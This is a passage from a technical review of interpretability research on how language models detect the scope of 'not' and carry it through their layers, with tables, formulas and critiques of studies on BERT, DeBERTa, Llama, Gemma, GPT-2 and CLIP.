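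Some details fit the linguistic notion of scope less well. The gain in detecting "not" was larger to the left of the cue than to the right, and largest for the word immediately before it. At that position, the comparison is mostly between the subject of a negated verb ("I'm not going") and whatever precedes a phrase such as "not wanting anyone to see me", so the probe may have picked up a difference between the two constructions. For polarity items, words in the scope to the left of "not" also gave better predictions than words outside the scope, although the licensing scope should have stood out because "any" is allowed only there.

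### Clauses or scopes?

The scope of "not" usually coincides with a clause, and words in the same clause may share information regardless of negation. Kletz and colleagues tested this by repeating the first experiment on the larger RoBERTa with four ordinary words in place of "not". If the model marks the scope of negation specifically, a word like "house" should leave no stronger trace in its own clause than in a neighbouring one.

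| Word to detect | Accuracy, same clause (%) | Accuracy, other clauses (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| often | 82.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |
| house | 83.7 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| wrote | 85.7 | 82.4 | 3.3 |
| big | 80.5 | 79.4 | 1.1 |

For "not", the gain in this model was 2.6 points. "House" has no scope, yet its trace follows clause boundaries more closely than the trace of "not" does. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kletz and colleagues excluded coordinated clauses and parentheses from the scope of "not" but included them in the clauses of the other words. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model represents clauses and that the apparent marking of scope is a by-product. Distance had a stronger effect than either clauses or scope.

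This objection also applies to the polarity results, even though 7.4 and 8.7 points are more than any ordinary word achieved. The hidden "any" is itself in the scope, so words in the scope share a clause with it as well as with "not". Kletz and colleagues controlled for the distance to "not" but not for the distance to the hidden word, and they ran no clause control for this task.

A model that represented only which clause contains "not" would interpret most sentences correctly, but it would make errors when the scope of the negation differs from that clause. In "I don't think it will rain", for example, listeners apply the negation to "it will rain", a clause that does not contain it. To find out whether a model relies on scope or on the clause, experimenters need sentences like this one and a task whose answer depends on scope.

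### A causal test in BERT

Inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, meet part of this need. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduces MoNLI, a dataset with 2,678 sentence pairs in which one noun has been replaced by a more general or more specific one. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication.

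A short algorithm solves the whole dataset. Let $r = +1$ if the replacement makes the noun more general and $r = -1$ if it makes it more specific, and let $n = 1$ if the sentences contain "not" and 0 otherwise. The answer is

$$y = r\,(-1)^{n}$$

where $+1$ means that the second sentence follows and $-1$ that it doesn't.

A version of BERT trained on an ordinary inference dataset got 94.4% of the affirmative pairs right and 2.2% of the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%, so it was treating negated sentences almost exactly as if they were affirmative. After further training on negated examples, it got 90.0% of the negated pairs right, even for nouns it had not seen replaced in a negated sentence during that training.

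Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the trained model computes $r$ as a separate step and combines it with the negation afterwards. Probes were of little help, since they could read $r$ accurately at 34 of the 36 places examined. So the researchers swapped vectors between examples, a form of activation patching that they called an interchange intervention. Take the pair in which "not holding plants" is followed by "not holding flowers", where the correct answer is that the second sentence follows. Now insert a vector from another pair, in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". If that vector carries $r$ and the model uses it, the model should behave as if the noun had become more general and should answer that the second sentence does not follow. In general, inserting the vector from example $j$ into example $i$ should produce

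$$y = r_j\,(-1)^{n_i}$$

They made about 7 million swaps, one for each pair of examples, in layer 3, at the replaced noun in the second sentence. A search then found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. If the swaps had affected the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. But the largest group contains less than 4% of the dataset. The search was not exhaustive and covered only one location, so the model may follow the algorithm more widely.

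The experiment is good evidence that, for at least some words, BERT computes the relation between two words and then reverses it under negation. It does not test scope, because every "not" in MoNLI applies to the replaced noun. The algorithm only needs to check whether "not" is present, so a model that did the same would pass.

### When "not" applies to something else

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) closes this loophole. It turns each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI examples into six, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the replaced noun. In the table below, "horse" becomes "racehorse" in each sentence, and the model decides whether the new sentence follows from the original.

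If $s$ is the number of negations that apply to the noun, the correct answer is $r(-1)^{s}$, so two negations cancel out. She et al. describe two flawed shortcuts. A model could ignore negation and answer $r$, or it could ignore scope and reverse the answer whenever it finds exactly one negation anywhere in the sentence. Each shortcut is right in four of the six conditions, for an overall score of 67%, so distinguishing them requires comparing accuracy across the conditions.

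The table adds another shortcut that She and colleagues do not discuss, which is to reverse the answer if there is a negation in the same clause as the noun. The last two columns give the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after training on general inference data and after additional training on MoNLI.

| Sentence | Ignore negation | Count negations | Same clause | DeBERTa, general (%) | DeBERTa, plus MoNLI (%) |
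|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cowboy fell off a horse | right | right | right | 82.0 | 96.2 |
| The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | right | wrong | right | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | right | right | right | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | right | right | wrong | 91.0 | 8.9 |
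| The cowboy did not fall off a horse | wrong | right | right | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | wrong | wrong | right | 5.0 | 100.0 |

With general training, DeBERTa behaves as if it ignored negation. After training on MoNLI, it handles the second and sixth sentences well, so it is not simply counting negations. It has learned to disregard a "not" that belongs to another part of the sentence, although MoNLI contains no such cases.

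It fails only on the double negation, as the same-clause rule predicts. The result fits equally well with a model that recognises scope correctly but has never learned that two negations cancel out, since MoNLI has no double negations to learn this from. When She and colleagues trained DeBERTa on their own examples, it got every condition right.

They also tested InstructGPT, a 2022 text-generation model from OpenAI. With their best prompt it scored 82% overall, but only 69% on the fifth type of sentence and 43% on the sixth. It did much better when they put the same kind of distinction into short stories. In one story Glen "isn't just a fan" of learning maths, and in another he is not a fan. In both, Glen then finds out that he must take calculus, and the model has to continue the story. InstructGPT wrote a suitable continuation in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. It evidently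 distinguished the two uses of negation in stories, but failed on an unfamiliar logic exercise that tested the same kind of distinction.

A model's correct answers don't show how it reached them. She et al. describe two correct algorithms, one that checks each negation separately and one that counts the negations that apply. Both give the same answers, so only interventions on the model's internal vectors could distinguish them. She et al. propose these experiments as future work.

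### Models that generate text

Causal research on scope in models that generate text still seems scarce. The nearest recent study, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026), uses function vectors, which summarise a task that a model has picked up from examples. To build one, the experimenter gives the model many prompts, each with ten solved examples, and averages the output of a few influential attention heads over these prompts. The experimenter then adds the result to the residual stream while the model reads a new sentence without examples. If the model performs the task, the vector was enough to convey it.

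Yanaka and Yamamoto tried this, and a variant that replaces the residual stream at the last token, on GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B. In finding the negation cue, the best vectors produced the right answer about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. In marking the scope, they produced it between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and the answer format. These percentages cover only sentences that the model had solved with ten examples in the prompt.

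The answer format makes it hard to judge whether this means the models have no compact representation of scope. With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3 copied out the scope correctly in 76.0% of sentences but correctly named the last word of the scope in only 32.6%. A model that can copy out the whole scope presumably has the information needed to name its last word. Both models scored zero when they had to write the scope as a string of zeros and ones. Stating a word's scope is also a different skill from interpreting it correctly, and many people who understand "not" would struggle to bracket its scope.

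Other causal studies of such models vary whether a negation is present, not what it applies to. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) swaps vectors between affirmative and negated versions of a prompt, as do Yoon and colleagues in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues add a negation direction to every word of the source sentence, so their experiment can't show whether words inside the scope respond differently from words outside it. A sparse feature described in a later section is active on words in negated contexts. This suggests that hidden states may mark scope, but it raises the same question about clauses.

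There is at least behavioural evidence on double negation. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests whether a later sentence can refer back to something mentioned earlier. "It is red" can follow "Ann owns a car" but not "Ann doesn't own a car", and it can also follow "It's not true that Ann doesn't own a car". All the models tested preferred such continuations after an affirmative sentence to those after a negated one. Three had difficulty preferring continuations after double negation to those after single negation, and two versions of Llama 3.1-8B showed the opposite preference.

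The models may have interpreted the double negatives correctly but treated them as unusual, since such sentences are complex and presumably rare. Adding "in fact", which often accompanies a double negative, strengthened most models' preference for double over single negation. But it also made all of them wrongly prefer the single negation to the plain affirmative. The phrase probably made the continuation more probable by association, so the test can't distinguish tracking scope from familiarity with the phrase.

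None of these studies of text-generating models examines how "not" interacts with quantifiers such as "every". A sentence like "Everybody didn't leave" would be a useful test because its two readings have the same words and clause boundaries and differ only in scope. The preceding text could make clear which reading was meant. If the internal vectors still differed after controlling for that text, the difference could not come from the clause structure.

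## How the signal from "not" travels through the layers

In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model forms its prediction at the last word, "a", four words after "not". Attention heads must carry the signal from "not" to "a", either directly or through the words in between. The evidence favours the indirect route, in which early layers copy the signal onto words that follow "not" and attention heads near the middle of the network then carry it to the final position.

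### From "not" to "amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues looked for traces of "not" at the last token of the denied phrase, here the end of "amphibian". They saved the residual stream at this position after every layer of Llama 3.1-8B, for both the negated prompts and their affirmative counterparts with "indeed". They trained a probe to tell the two apart.

Each vector contains thousands of numbers, and there were only 648 pairs of prompts, so a probe using all of the numbers could have separated almost any two groups in the training data. Zhou and colleagues first reduced each vector to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most, ignoring which ones come from negated prompts. They then applied linear discriminant analysis to these two numbers to find the direction that best separates the negated prompts from the others. They kept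 the direction from the layer where the training prompts separated best, and checked at each layer how well vectors from unseen prompts separated along it.

By layer 4 of 32, the probe was almost perfect. It used only two dimensions, so negation is probably one of the main ways the vectors at this position differ.

This is still a fairly easy test. "Not" comes only two words before "amphibian", so a head that copies information from nearby words would be enough to leave a trace of "not" there. The probe also had to distinguish "not" from "indeed", so it may have succeeded partly by detecting "indeed".

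The trace may do little more than mark a phrase as negated. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the two dimensions, the step from each affirmative vector to its negated counterpart pointed in much the same direction, whatever the phrase. They think the vector for "not an amphibian" could plausibly be the vector for "amphibian" plus a vector for "not". If so, the model would still have to work out which animals remain possible.

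### From the denied phrase to the final position

Zhou and colleagues used path patching to find where the signal reaches "a". They ran the model on the affirmative prompt and saved what the attention heads in a few neighbouring layers, such as 12 to 14, wrote into the residual stream at the final position. Then they ran the negated prompt, replacing the same heads' outputs with the saved ones. The heads in all other layers kept their attention weights from the normal negated run, so the swap could not redirect their attention, but the MLP layers recomputed their outputs.

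If the model correctly preferred "mammal" before the swap but "frog" after it, the correct answer must have depended on what the original heads wrote. Zhou and colleagues swapped several layers at once because heads in neighbouring layers may do the same job, in which case replacing one layer alone would have little effect.

However, a change of answer in this experiment has two possible causes. The negated run loses the information its own heads had brought in, but it also gains information from a prompt whose right answer is "frog". Their attention-sink ablation of neighbouring layers, applied at the same position, removes information without importing any from the affirmative prompt, so a switch to "frog" can only come from the loss.

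Both methods point to the heads around layer 14 of Llama 3.1-8B, just before the shortcut heads. In Mistral-7B, the important attention is also in the middle layers. In these experiments, Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits over several correct and several incorrect answers to each prompt, so the result does not depend on how the model treats one word, such as "mammal".

Neither method shows which words the heads near layer 14 read from. Ablation cuts these heads off from every word between the first token and "a", so the missing information could have come from "amphibian", from "is", or directly from "not". Zhou and colleagues infer that it comes from the denied phrase because the probe finds the signal there in earlier layers. This inference is reasonable, but confirming it would require cutting the connections from different words separately.

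### Which words pass the signal on

Yoon and colleagues did this in Gemma 3-12B, an instruction-following model with 48 layers, numbered from 0. They divided the words of a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" into groups: the negation cue, the words that specify the category of the answer ("the capital of"), the words that determine the original answer ("Spain"), and the rest. The contribution of a group $G$ to position $t$ in one layer is

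$$c_{G \to t} = \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{s \in G} \alpha_{t,s}^h \, v_s^h$$

Here $v_s^h$ is the information that head $h$ can read at position $s$, $\alpha_{t,s}^h$ is the weight it gives to that position, and $W_O^h$ converts the result into the format of the residual stream. To test one path, Yoon and colleagues subtracted this contribution from the attention output at $t$ and added the corresponding contribution from the other version of the question:

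$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t - c_{G \to t}^{\text{current}} + c_{G \to t}^{\text{paired}}$$

Yoon and colleagues left the contributions of all other words to that output unchanged. They made the swap in both directions, four layers at a time, and measured how far it moved the model's preference towards its preference for the other question.

Let $g$ be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. When the swap goes into the negated question, the shift is

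$$\frac{g_{\text{neg}} - g_{\text{swapped}}}{g_{\text{neg}} - g_{\text{aff}}}$$

For example, suppose "Paris" leads "Madrid" by 2 on the negated question and trails it by 8 on the affirmative one, a difference of 10. If a swap reduces the lead from 2 to 1, the shift is 10%. The table gives the largest shift for each path, averaged over the six datasets. It covers 1,540 question pairs for which the model had changed its answer under negation.

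| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue to category words | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| Category words to final position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| Other words to final position | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| "Spain" to final position | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| Cue directly to final position | any | 1.3 |

The direct path from "not" to the final position has almost no effect. Most of the signal seems to go first to words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, then to the final position in layers 22 to 25. A direct contribution spread over many layers would look small in any four of them, but it would have to be spread very thinly to match the indirect paths.

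The path from "Spain" works differently. Yoon and colleagues separately swapped the attention weights and the information available at "Spain", and found that the effect came mainly from the weights. Under negation, the final position attends less to "Spain". This change peaks later than the others, so it probably results from the signal's arrival at the final position rather than being another route there.

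Each figure comes from a separate intervention, and Yoon and colleagues warn that the paths can interact and that the peaks don't identify a single sequence of steps. Words outside the named groups matter as much as the category words in layers 22 to 25. One of the six datasets contains sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where the category words come before "not" and so can't receive information from it. The average of 15.1% for the main route, from the cue to the category words, therefore probably understates its importance in ordinary questions.

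### Is negation a late switch?

*How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, argues against the idea that a model processes the question as if "not" were absent, arrives at "Madrid", and then reverses its preference at the final position in the last few layers. If negation worked that way, the vectors at "the capital of" would not need to change. The study uses pairs of factual prompts with and without negation, along with interventions on the models' internal vectors.

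In "The capital of Spain is Madrid", researchers call Spain the subject, Madrid the object, and "capital of" the relation between them. According to the study, negation first joins the information about the relation and then moves to the final position in middle-to-late layers. The model then shifts away from the original object, partly by attending less to the subject. This account closely matches that of Yoon and colleagues, since the relation corresponds to their category words and the subject corresponds to "Spain". The two are not fully independent evidence, because both rely on Gemma 3 and factual questions.

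The study concludes that models so often get negated facts wrong because the negation, although they have access to it, has to modify several stages of fact recall. A weak effect at any of these stages could leave "Madrid" ahead.

### A shared direction at the final position

The signal that reaches the final position could carry no information about the particular answer, or it could already favour an alternative such as "Paris". To distinguish these possibilities, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final-position vector for each affirmative question from the vector for its negated version and compared the differences across questions. If the signal already contained the answer, the differences should vary between questions.

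The individual differences were very similar. Their average is a negation direction, and at layer 22 they had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it would be close to 0 for two random vectors with this many dimensions. On average, up to 27% of a difference vector's squared length lies outside the shared direction ($1 - 0.853^2 \approx 0.27$), and this part could carry information about the particular question.

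The shared direction may reflect more than negation. Zhou and colleagues added a word like "indeed" to the affirmative version, but Yoon and colleagues did not, so part of the direction could reflect the extra word in the negated version or the oddness of the question.

To test whether the model uses the direction, they subtracted it from the vector at the final position while the model read the negated question:

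$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{neg}} - \beta d$$

Here $d$ is the layer's negation direction and $\beta$ is the strength of the intervention. The effect was greatest around layer 25, where the model returned to its original answer to the affirmative question in up to 48.6% of cases. The outputs of later attention and MLP layers also moved towards their values for that question, even though the intervention changed only one vector. So the direction has a causal effect on both later layers and the model's answer.

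In the other half of cases, the answer did not revert. The part of the signal outside the shared direction may have been enough to preserve the answer. The intervention also left the other words unchanged, so later heads could still pick up the negation from them.

The results for other models are more mixed. The table shows how often each model gave its original answer to the negated question, with and without one full subtraction ($\beta = 1$) at a layer Yoon and colleagues fixed for that model. The last column gives the layer where the subtraction shifted the model's preference most.

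| Model | Layer tested | Original answer, direction intact (%) | Original answer, direction removed (%) | Shift in preference (%) | Layer with the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 | 22.1 | 18 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 24.6 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 | −1.2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 18 |

The third column should be zero, since Yoon and colleagues selected cases in which the model had changed its answer under negation. It reaches 19.6% for Llama, which suggests that the measure is fairly noisy.

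Removing the direction at layer 24 of Llama had no effect, probably because that layer is too late in the network. In a follow-up on the two factual datasets, Yoon and colleagues removed it at layer 14 and kept removing it as the model generated its answer. This produced a shift of 21.0%, close to the figures for Gemma. The same follow-up at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B produced a shift of only 5.0%, so a single shared direction seems to account for less of the effect in that model.

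### The GPT-2 study

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* places the processing of negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers. Its evidence is much weaker than this conclusion suggests, mainly because of how it scores the model. For a target word $t$, an affirmative beginning $a$ and a negated beginning $n$, the study defines a Negation Effect Score:

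$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

The score is positive when the target is less probable after the negated beginning, and the study counts every positive score as a failure. This seems backwards for factual sentences. A model that handles negation correctly should give the target "Paris" a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is". On the study's sentences about capitals, GPT-2 "failed" in 100% of pairs, with an average score of 2.04. Negation always lowered the target's probability, typically to about an eighth of its affirmative value. Zhou and colleagues would treat a shift like this as a sign of sensitivity, although they compare two answers rather than one.

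Other sentences in the study, including those in the main experiments, have no correct sign. They are statements about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and neither is wrong without facts about the subject. The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to meaning. After "is not", words such as "a" and "only" become likely, which leaves less probability for any noun.

The interventions have a related problem. The study used 938 pairs to rank heads by how much the score changed when their outputs came from the affirmative run, then tested the top heads on another 402 pairs. In the negated run, setting these heads' outputs to zero raised the average score, and inserting their outputs from the affirmative run raised it further. The study interprets this as proof that the heads carry an "affirmative signal".

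That seems inconsistent with its own formula. The interventions don't change $P(t \mid a)$, so a higher score means that $P(t \mid n)$ fell. But inserting an affirmative signal should make the negated run more like the affirmative one. If every internal vector came from the affirmative run, the two probabilities would be equal and the score would be zero. The average score for these sentences was 0.96 before any intervention, so an affirmative signal should have lowered it, but the intervention raised it.

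Zeroing randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the selected heads influence the target's probability. But they may help to predict verbs with or without negation. Zeroing the same heads in the affirmative run would have tested this.

The effect also reverses on outside data. On xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs, zeroing the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative outputs raised it to 0.764. A 0.007 change in the score is about a 0.7% change in the target's probability. The study suggests that the heads favour affirmative statements in its own sentences, so removing them can help the model handle negation correctly. This contradicts its main finding that removing them from those sentences weakens the model's sensitivity to negation.

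The study could not have shown how the signal moves between words, because it intervened only at the last token before the target. If the target in the main experiments is the verb, as the examples suggest, that token is usually part of the negation cue, as in "cannot", so the signal does not need to move there from another word.

### Tracing "no" in CLIP

The model CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image. Its text encoder is a 12-layer transformer in which, as in Llama, each word attends only to earlier ones. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) traced the word "no" through this encoder using pairs such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They ran the affirmative sentence, replaced the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the negated sentence, and measured how much of the difference between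 the two sentences' scores this reproduced.

When the negated caption was the wrong one, the vector at "no" reproduced 69–90% of the difference in layers 1 to 3 but only 18% in layer 4. In layer 4 the share rose from 7% to 36% at the full stop and from 1% to 19% at the end-of-text token. The end-of-text token, from which CLIP takes its final output, had the largest effect from layer 7 onwards. When the negated caption was the correct one, much of the signal also passed through the noun, which reproduced 60% of the difference in layer 4. The head that responded most strongly to "no" was also in layer 4, and the full stop attended to "no" more than any other position did.

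CLIP chose the right caption in only 69% of cases, and the tracing results above come from the cases it got clearly right. But the heads attended to "no" about equally whether CLIP chose correctly or not. As with the negated questions, a failure to detect the word probably doesn't explain the errors.

### Where the routes agree

The closest agreement concerns Llama 3.1-8B, which two groups examined independently. Zhou and colleagues found that their negated prompts depended most on attention near layer 14 of the base model. In the instruction-following version, Yoon and colleagues found that removing the negation direction had its largest effect at layer 13, the fourteenth layer because they count from zero. The groups used different prompts and different interventions, so the match is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

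The signal reaches the final position at a similar relative depth in other models. Layers 22 to 25 of Gemma 3-12B are about halfway through the network, and in CLIP the last position takes over slightly after the midpoint. The GPT-2 study also points to layers near the middle, but its problems make it weak evidence.

The timing of the earlier step is less certain. A probe can detect "not" at the denied phrase by layer 4 of Llama, while in Gemma the transfer to the category words has its greatest effect in layers 8 to 11. These results come from different models and different kinds of measurement. A probe detects the signal as soon as it is present, but patching detects it only where a change affects the answer, and the layers with the most effect may come later.

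In Llama, Gemma and CLIP, the signal first appears at words or punctuation after the cue and dominates at the final position only in later layers. The interventions in Llama and Gemma show that it reaches the final position many layers before the output, early enough to influence how the model retrieves and selects an answer.

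## What the model computes for "not Y"

By the middle layers, the final position contains a signal that the text negates something. The later layers then have to turn this signal into a preference for "mammal" over "frog", or for "Paris" over "Madrid". They could suppress the answers that the negation rules out, or build a representation of "not Y" that favours other answers. There is evidence for both, and for a cruder process in which the model promotes the same alternative whatever the question excludes.

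### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues state two hypotheses about how the model completes prompts of the form "An X that is not Y is a". Under suppression, the model would raise the logits of words that fit X, then lower the logits of words that also fit Y. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it would raise the logits of animals in general, then lower those of "frog" and "toad". Under construction, the model would first form a vector for "not an amphibian", and that vector would raise the logits of particular answers such as "mammal".

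A single prediction can't distinguish the two, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Lowering "frog" by 3 has the same effect as raising every other word by 3. But the hypotheses make different predictions about the answers that remain. Let $\ell_X(t)$ be the logit that token $t$ would get from X alone. In its simplest form, suppression gives

$$\ell(t) = \ell_X(t) - c\,\mathbb{I}[t \text{ fits } Y]$$

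If neither "dog" nor "salmon" fits Y, the subtraction leaves both alone. "Dog" should therefore lead "salmon" by the same amount after "not an amphibian" as after "not a bird". Construction instead adds a term that depends on Y:

$$\ell(t) = \ell_X(t) + r_{\text{not }Y}(t)$$

In this case, the ranking of the remaining answers can change with Y, so the clearest test is to keep X fixed, change Y, and see whether the model promotes different alternatives.

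Earlier work made suppression plausible. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses an attention head that lowers the logits of words it attends to. A head like this could implement negation if "not" directed its attention to "amphibian", but it would have to counteract the effect of mentioning the word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) gave nine open models "do not mention X" instructions, followed by other material. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a paradox in which negating X makes it more accessible.

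### What the attention layers promote

Zhou and colleagues looked for both processes in Llama 3.1-8B. They applied the logit lens to the attention output of layers 10 to 18 at the final position of each negated prompt. This range includes the heads around layer 14 that are necessary for negation. The attention output favoured "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean".

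To count such cases, Zhou and colleagues gave the ten highest-scoring tokens from each layer to another language model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to pick out any related to "not Y". It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. It also found words related to Y among the lowest-scoring tokens for more than 30% of the prompts. For example, when Y was "Europe", the attention output lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14, and Mistral-7B showed a similar trend. They conclude that the model uses both mechanisms but relies more on construction.

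The 80% figure rests on a lenient criterion, since one match among 90 tokens (ten from each of nine layers) is enough. The annotating model's instructions exclude weak or speculative connections, but they include a loose worked example, which counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" on the grounds that something that remains has not decomposed.

"Asia" and "America" also belong to the same small set of words, so a head might promote "America" after "Asia" with or without a negation. Running the same annotation on the affirmative prompts would have tested this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such control. The peak at layer 14 is some evidence against this explanation, because accidental matches should be about equally common in every layer.

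The comparison between 80% and 30% is also uneven. Far more words fit "not a gas" than "gas", so the annotating model has more ways to find a match. A logit lens applied only to the negated prompt also misses one kind of suppression. Suppose a head raises "frog" strongly on the affirmative prompt and only slightly on the negated one. The head promotes "frog" less under negation, but "frog" won't appear among the lowest-scoring tokens, so detecting the change requires comparing the two prompts.

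### Features in the later MLP layers

Zhou and colleagues did compare prompts when they turned to the MLP layers, which process the signal after attention has delivered it. Let $x$ be the output of a component and $u_t$ the unembedding vector for token $t$. Leaving out the final rescaling step, they scored each component by

$$s = (x_{P_-} - x_{P_+}) \cdot (u_{y_-} - u_{y_+})$$

The score is positive if the component does more to favour "mammal" over "frog" when the prompt contains "not". A second score compares the negated prompt with the same prompt after attention-sink ablation. The MLP layers that ranked in the top ten on both scores were roughly layers 17 to 25. Their outputs were then split into sparse features, which were scored in the same way.

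The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand, with about 50 features for each. For 8 of the prompts, they found a total of 13 interpretable features that promoted suitable answers. For operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not gases at room temperature, another promoted "metal" and "silver". For the remaining prompts, either the features were not interpretable or the autoencoder's reconstruction lacked the relevant part of the output.

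The words that the features lowered most were mostly uninterpretable. This is some evidence for construction, because the score would select a feature that lowered "frog" as readily as one that raised "mammal". But the success rate was 8 in 20, so the last step remains unexplained for most prompts.

The readable features also look like ordinary topics. The one for "not biodegradable" promotes "plastic", "trash" and "litter", and is presumably active in many texts about rubbish that contain no negation. So "constructing" a representation of "not biodegradable" may mean activating a concept the model already associates with the phrase. That is easier than working out everything the phrase allows, but it should work only where such a concept exists.

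### Antonym heads

For some words, an attention head could supply the alternative directly by converting a word into its opposite. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a way to find such heads from their weights alone. If $E$ is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $W_{VO}$ is the transformation a head applies to the information it reads, then

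$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. The head's score for a relation such as "word to antonym" is the fraction of word pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", in which the second word's entry is among the highest in the first word's row (the top 25 for Llama 3.1).

Elhelo and Geva then ran the model on short prompts such as "This is a document about hot" and checked which words each head promoted. For antonyms in Llama 3.1-8B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and the scores from the prompts was 0.90 when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.86 when it could attend to the whole prompt. So the weights predict quite well which heads produce antonyms.

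However, these prompts contain no negation. The experiment shows that some heads can turn "hot" into "cold", but it doesn't show that "not" makes them do so. Something would have to control these heads, or the model would also promote "cold" when a text calls something hot. Antonym heads could at best explain part of construction, because words like "amphibian" and "Madrid" have no antonym.

### How Gemma arrives at "Paris"

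Yoon and colleagues give an account in which suppression is more important. They studied Gemma 3-12B on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and looked for components whose behaviour at the final position changes after the negation signal arrives. They ranked attention heads by how much their attention changed. They ranked MLP neurons, the individual units within an MLP layer, by

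$$S = \Delta m \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial m}$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the change in the neuron's activation under negation, and $g$ is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. A high score suggests that the change in the neuron favours "Paris" over "Madrid". The positive scores were fairly concentrated, with the top 1% of neurons accounting for 40% of the total.

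Yoon and colleagues describe three changes:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer weaken. One of them, head 13 in layer 31, attends much less to "Spain" and gives "Madrid" less support.
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of" and promote the category of the answer. For a question about colour, one of these heads promotes "color", "colour" and "pigment".
- Certain MLP neurons promote particular candidates within the category. They tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answers differ.

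To test these components, they ran the negated question with selected components reset to their values from the affirmative question. The table shows the average change in each answer's log-probability. An increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

| Intervention on the negated question | Original answer ("Madrid") | New answer ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| Restore what one head (layer 31, head 13) reads from "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 |
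| Restore the outputs of five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 |
| Restore the five heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 |
| Double the change in the 256 neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 |

Restoring the heads and neurons together moved the model's preference 35% of the way back to its preference on the affirmative question, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components. On the two factual datasets, removing the negation direction at layer 24 brought back the original answer in 57% of cases. When Yoon and colleagues removed the direction but gave the selected heads and neurons their normal values from the negated question, the original answer came back in only 17%. Much of the direction's effect in Gemma therefore passes through these components. Fixing the selected components in this way also lowered the rate in three other models, though the rate started much lower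 in Llama and Qwen.

Some of the figures fit the three descriptions poorly. Doubling the neurons' change cut the probability of "Paris" to about a third and that of "Madrid" by a factor of nearly 4,000. If the neurons mainly promoted "Paris", its probability should have risen. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is mainly to suppress the original answer.

One of the category heads raises a similar problem. When Yoon and colleagues removed head 8 in layer 25, the new answer became less probable, but the original answer became about four times more probable. If the head only promoted cities in general, it would support both "Madrid" and "Paris", and removing it should make both less probable. It must therefore somehow suppress the original answer, whether or not it also promotes the category. The division into three roles is a simplification, and suppression appears to be part of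 all three.

### The subspace experiment

Yoon and colleagues also asked which information in the final-position vector changes under negation. They used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small set of directions whose contents can be swapped between prompts to produce a chosen effect. Take two affirmative questions, $x$ about Spain and $x'$ about France. The swap is

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + UU^{\top}\left[h(x') - h(x)\right]$$

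In this formula, $U$ consists of four perpendicular directions of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no longer stands for the unembedding matrix. Multiplying by $UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along these four directions, so the rest of the vector for Spain doesn't change.

They trained two kinds of subspace by adjusting the four directions:

- For the candidate subspace, both questions ask for the same kind of answer. The swap should make the model answer the question about Spain with "Paris". Each category has its own candidate subspace.
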